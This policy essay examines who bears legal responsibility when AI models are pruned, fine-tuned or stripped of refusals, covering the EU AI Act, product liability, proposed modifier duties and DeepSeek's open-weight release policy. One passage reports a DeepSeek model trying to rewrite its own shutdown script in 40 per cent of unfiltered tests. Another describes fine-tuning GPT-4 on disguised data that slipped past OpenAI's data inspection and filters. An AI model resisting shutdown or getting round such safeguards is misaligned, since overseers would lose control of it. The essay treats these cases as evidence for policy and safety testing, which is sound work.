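Suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applications using Mistral-7B, and a customer prunes half the model's weights with Wanda. In the bias experiments, this pruning nearly doubled the share of stereotyped answers. CERRE suggests that a significant effect on bias should count as one sign of a substantial modification, so the customer might well become the provider of the tool. Under the rule for general-purpose models, the same pruning would have no legal consequence.

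A company can become a provider by changing what a model is used for, even if it leaves the weights unchanged. In one of CERRE's examples, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

CERRE also describes harder cases. A vendor might replace the model inside a hiring tool with a newer one. The HR department using the tool might retrain it on recent applications and slightly change how well it performs for different demographic groups. A hospital system that estimates surgical risk might pass its scores to a second system that monitors patients for complications afterwards. Recalibrating the first could make the second less reliable, even though nobody had changed the second. A pruned model that feeds other software could cause the same problem, and testing the pruned model alone would not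 reveal it.

This rule also has a gap, because a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned for it and assessed it initially. A provider could include a pruned version in that assessment, which would be reasonable if it had tested that version. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the changes they foresee. It also warns that many small updates, none of them substantial alone, could add up to a large change, and suggests that the authorities consider periodic reassessments, which the one-third rule does not include.

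CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Its series of reports received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, although CERRE says its authors work independently. The concern is still reasonable, because requiring a new assessment after every small correction could also discourage safety fixes.

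These duties do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in service by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Companies may therefore have to decide whether compressing the model inside an older product counts as a significant design change.

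### Liability for damage

A modifier that stays below the one-third threshold can still face claims for compensation. The Commission states that its guidelines concern only the AI Act, not other EU laws such as those on liability.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, can be liable for defects as if they had made it. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Pruning the model in a medical device could meet this test, even if it took only a few minutes of computing.

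The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so a rejected job applicant would need to rely on other laws. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably exempt many hobbyists who upload altered models. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product could still be liable for harm the product causes.

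## Proposals for who should answer for a modified model

Under the EU's one-third rule, hardly anyone who alters a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, and the original provider can't foresee every change others will make. Williams and colleagues, writing about the EU and the UK, compare three responses to this problem. A government could place duties on the modifier, place them on the original provider, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

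### Duties on the modifier

A law could require modifiers to register or to update the original developer's documentation. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring them to test the altered model for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. A law could also forbid particular changes, such as fine-tuning on data about chemical or nuclear materials. If the original developer has written a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release), the modifier might only have to show that the altered copy stays within the safety case's limits.

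The main benefit of holding modifiers responsible is that a regulator could act directly against whoever made a dangerous change. Otherwise, a modifier can remove safeguards that the law required the upstream developer to build, and the regulator has to hope that the developer will respond. Even a simple register of modifiers would help, because regulators know little about who alters models or why.

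But there are many modifiers. Williams and colleagues cite a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Microsoft's hosted service for customising OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs would burden small firms most, and some modifiers would ignore the law because they expected no one to enforce it. Others would not know they had weakened a model's safety. For example, Hostinger's tests of its pruned models would not have shown whether the models refused fewer harmful requests.

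Williams and colleagues therefore sketch a narrow rule that covers only people who modify an already regulated model. These modifiers would take on duties if they significantly alter the model's safeguards "intentionally or knowingly", or if they have another reason to believe that the risk has become unacceptable, such as a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability on high-risk tasks, or heavy use of computing power. They would then have to register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have controlled it, for instance by confining the model to a restricted environment.

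This rule would cover someone who strips a regulated model's refusals, which the EU's compute threshold does not. It would probably not cover a company that prunes the same model to save memory and never tests its refusals, because that company has not knowingly altered a safeguard, and pruning neither makes a model more capable nor uses much computing. If the company tested its pruned copy and found lost refusals, it would know about the damage and have to register, so the rule could discourage testing. Requiring a short refusal test from anyone who releases an altered copy of a regulated model would remove the incentive not to test. An upstream developer could also publish a list of alterations known to weaken its model, which would give modifiers the warning that the rule relies on.

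The amount of computing used to alter a model is a weak sign of danger, even when the alteration adds abilities. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on improvements made after a model's main training. Most of the techniques studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

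Williams and colleagues do not recommend imposing these duties yet. They want governments to first monitor cases of harm and find out whether modified models were involved. The researchers found few verified cases, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. That difficulty also weakens their plan, because people run altered models on their own machines, where nobody else keeps a record, and a low count of proven cases would therefore be poor evidence that harm is rare.

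### Duties on the upstream developer

A government could instead require the upstream developer to consider likely modifications when assessing a model's risks, and to guard against the dangerous ones where possible. The developer might leave a safety margin in its tests to allow for later improvements, check the identity of customers who fine-tune its models, or state in its licence which changes are unsafe.

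Upstream developers are far fewer than modifiers and usually have more money and expertise, and several already take some of these steps. Williams and colleagues conclude that any law on upstream developers should include such duties, but accept that many of the measures are impractical for open models. A regulator would also have no direct power over a modifier who got around the measures, and a company barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do it. Some developers might respond by forbidding all modification or by watching their customers much more closely.

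Developers of open-weight models have to do most of the useful safety work before release. They can't predict every fine-tune, but they can predict that someone will remove the model's refusals, so they should assess the model as if it had none. If that version would be too dangerous, they can leave hazardous material out of the training text or keep the weights private. Holding developers responsible for this foreseeable change is much fairer than making them answer for everything that strangers do to their models.

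### Liability law and voluntary guidance

Governments could also leave modifiers to tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others or their property. Courts would apply it only after harm had occurred, so a modifier who hurt nobody would pay no damages. Judges could apply it to dangers that legislators had not foreseen.

Liability is hard to prove because a victim has to show that a developer's carelessness caused the harm, but may not know which model was involved, let alone who altered it. Williams and colleagues mention that legislators could have the law presume a developer responsible unless it proves otherwise. An upstream developer's contract terms can also make the modifier cover the developer's losses. Even a successful claim against an anonymous hobbyist may be worth nothing.

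Voluntary guidance would work sooner. Williams and colleagues would advise modifiers to choose models that come with documentation and a way to report incidents, keep that documentation up to date, and assess any change that may have raised the risk. They would ask upstream developers to label versions clearly, recommend tests for altered copies, and warn modifiers whose changes look dangerous.

Guidance would suit a company like Hostinger, which could run the recommended refusal test alongside its own tests of marketing emails. It would not affect someone who wants to remove the refusals. Still, guidance requires no new legislation, lets governments try out a rule before making it compulsory, and may influence what a court regards as reasonable care. Williams and colleagues say governments should at least issue guidance.

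### Aircraft, medicines and copied files

Regulators in other industries set rules for people who change someone else's product. In the United States and the EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before commercial use. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and to get one it must test how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

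Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier might have to show that an altered model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. Medicines are regulated in a similar way. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original, for example in active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs permission for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

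Approval systems for modified aircraft and drugs work because the regulator has already approved the original, knows who is applying to change it, has accepted ways to compare the two versions, and can keep the altered product off the market. Aircraft are few, large and registered, and a drug manufacturer needs a factory and a licence.

Copied weights lack most of this. The EU requires the largest developers to notify it of their models but does not approve general-purpose models before release. Anyone can alter a downloaded copy without applying for approval, and making a new copy costs almost nothing. There is also no agreed test of equivalence, since Pacchiardi and colleagues left the threshold for their own measures to policymakers.

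The comparison fits better when the model is part of a regulated product. A regulator can identify and locate a company that sells medical software, and the original model has already been assessed, so the regulator can demand tests of a pruned version. One test of the weights also covers every copy with the same checksum, because those files are identical, whereas batches of a drug can differ.

Rules for dangerous chemicals are a closer match for hosted models. The EU's regulation on explosives precursors requires suppliers to verify that buyers have a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. A company that sells fine-tuning could do the same. These checks would be less useful for downloadable weights, because weights can be copied, while fertiliser gets used up. One approved downloader could share a model with thousands of others.

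EU food law requires each business to record where it got a product and whom it supplied. Someone who modifies a model could easily record which original they used and what they changed, and Williams and colleagues suggest this as a way to trace an incident back to the underlying model. However, nobody can recall downloaded weights the way a food company can recall a contaminated batch.

### What the upstream developer can decide

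The upstream developer's main decision is whether to release the weights. If it does, it can attach conditions or allow almost any use. The table compares these choices.

| | Customisation on the developer's servers | Weights under a licence with conditions | Weights under the MIT licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prune or edit the model | The developer | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |
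| Changes the developer can rule out | Any that its service does not offer | Those that the licence forbids | None |
| What it can do about a violation | Refuse the job or close the account | Sue, or ask a platform to remove the copy | Act only if someone drops the licence notice |
| Who sees the modifier's data | The developer | Nobody else, if the modifier runs it locally | Nobody else, if the modifier runs it locally |

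Hosting gives the developer the most control, but not complete control. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to follow harmful instructions. They disguised the training so that neither data inspection nor the filters on prompts and answers caught it. In another study, ordinary, harmless training data accidentally weakened the safeguards of hosted models. A provider therefore has to test each customised model as well as its training data. If a test fails, the provider can at least withdraw the model.

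A licence can forbid changes that the developer has no technical means to prevent. According to Williams and colleagues, many upstream developers' terms prohibit attempts to get around safety features. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*, a machine-written summary of one such licence, describes a broad right to build on the model with bans on certain uses, such as discrimination and harming minors. Anyone who passes on an altered version must hold its users to the same restrictions. Because the bans apply to uses, a modifier could accidentally weaken a model without violating the bans.

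According to the same summary, DeepSeek can remotely cut off people who break the terms. That may work for a hosted model, but not for a copy running offline on someone's laptop. To enforce the licence there, DeepSeek would have to find the person and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. It could more easily ask a platform to take down a public copy. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which makes a claim against someone who never agreed to the licence less certain. Altered copies of Meta's and Google's models are easy to find, so their licences have not kept such copies out of circulation.

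DeepSeek-R1 has the much simpler MIT licence, which, according to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026), allows commercial use, modification, distribution and private use, provided that people keep the copyright and licence notice. Perplexity and Multiverse Computing therefore didn't need DeepSeek's consent to undo the model's censorship. The licence also allows someone to remove every refusal. But it covers only what DeepSeek allows, and a modifier can still break the criminal law or owe compensation.

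### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy in the transparency centre on its website. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or to other programs will no longer be enough to publish its weights, which will need separate approval.

DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be among the most dangerous in one area.

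| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before open release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines" (unacceptable levels of risk), measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
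| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without the filters used in its hosted service. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's safeguards, compared with 12 per cent when filters were active.

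Switching off those filters shows how an unaltered download behaves, but not what the model would do after someone removed its trained refusals. That requires a further test, like OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss, and for a policy about open weights this test is at least as important. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people as a different case from one that also tends to do so. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model but less reassuring for open weights, because someone who modifies the model may be able to change its inclination to deceive while the ability remains.

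If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing an ability from a finished model is the least dependable option, because quantisation or retraining may restore it. DeepSeek would need to test whether either one does before relying on the removal.

The tiers also measure what a release adds to the models already available, not how dangerous the model is. This is a reasonable approach, since an attacker can already download a stronger model. But the standard will loosen over time, because once DeepSeek or a competitor publishes a new strongest open model, the next model only has to be slightly weaker to qualify for L1, even if both could help with a serious attack.

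Outsiders will find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee will have at least seven members from teams including management, security, legal, product and operations, with external experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek promises to separate the people who test models from those who release them, and to explain each release in the model's documentation. But it sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. 刘 says it is unclear whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

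Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that the policy does not close any existing model. It also leaves people who modify models as free as before. DeepSeek still publishes mainly under the MIT licence, so its control over an open model ends when it releases the weights.

### Platforms and criminal law

A platform often sits between the developer and the modifier. Williams and colleagues map the supply chain, adapting a 2024 report by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Their map includes the companies that train models, the people who modify them, the hubs and hosting services that supply them, and the end users. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs a store for customised versions. Williams and colleagues leave open whether hubs should have legal duties.

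A hub can make some checks itself because it often holds both the original and the altered file, along with the uploader's account details. It could use checksums to confirm that a copy described as unaltered matches the original. If the files differ, it could compare the refusals of the two versions instead of relying on the uploader's figures. This comparison would also help uploaders who had weakened a model without noticing.

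A law could reasonably require this much of a large hub, at least for the most capable models. Testing every small variant would cost more. People who wanted to avoid the checks could move to a smaller site, though fewer users would come across their models by chance.

Criminal law can deal with models made for a purpose that is always illegal. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such an offence depends on what the model is for, so it could apply to a small fine-tune that used almost no computing power. It could also let the police act before they can prove that anyone used the model to produce an image.

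The offence would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model after someone has removed its refusals. Such a model may produce illegal material on request, but its maker could say they had not optimised it to do so. Extending the offence to every model capable of producing the material would cover many ordinary models and the researchers who test them. Williams and colleagues also expected a wider UK bill on the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of September 2026 did not list one.

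### What restrictions would cost

Restrictions on modifiers would also affect researchers who study how safeguards fail. Wei and colleagues had to remove Llama 2's refusals in order to learn how few weights those refusals depended on. Under the rule that Williams and colleagues sketch, researchers who did this to a regulated model would have to register and show that they had controlled the risk, because they would have altered its safeguards intentionally. They could meet the second requirement by keeping the altered copy in a restricted environment. A better rule would reserve the heavier obligations for people who publish or sell altered weights, since a copy that stays in a laboratory poses much less risk.

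Restrictions can also protect large companies from competitors. About half of the start-ups that reached a billion-dollar valuation in 2024 worked on AI, according to Williams and colleagues, and new firms have less money for compliance. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories initially built their language models on Meta's Llama. If the law made upstream developers decide which modifications were safe, some would have a commercial reason to reject those that helped a rival.

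Privacy is the clearest reason to let people alter and run models themselves. A provider that has to watch for dangerous modifications may store customers' conversations for long periods. After the July break-in, Hugging Face was able to keep sensitive data in-house by running an open model. Inc. Russia notes that DeepSeek's MIT licence let businesses run R1 inside their own systems and let cloud companies offer it independently. If DeepSeek kept its best models closed, those customers would depend more on its service or have to turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others.

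Freedom to modify a model also lets people reject the original developer's values, but not always in the direction Perplexity and Multiverse chose. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version trained further to satisfy the Chinese government's rules, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that its designers meant it to avoid "politically sensitive content" as well as harmful speech and incitement to crime. It scored within 1 per cent of the original on tests including knowledge and mathematics.

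A law requiring DeepSeek's consent would have let the company veto all three projects. A law based on altered safeguards would have to define "safeguard". If any trained refusal counts, Perplexity would have to register for letting a model discuss Tiananmen Square, while Huawei might not, because it added refusals. Legislators could avoid this by listing the harms a safeguard must prevent, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems, and leaving modifiers free to change the rest.
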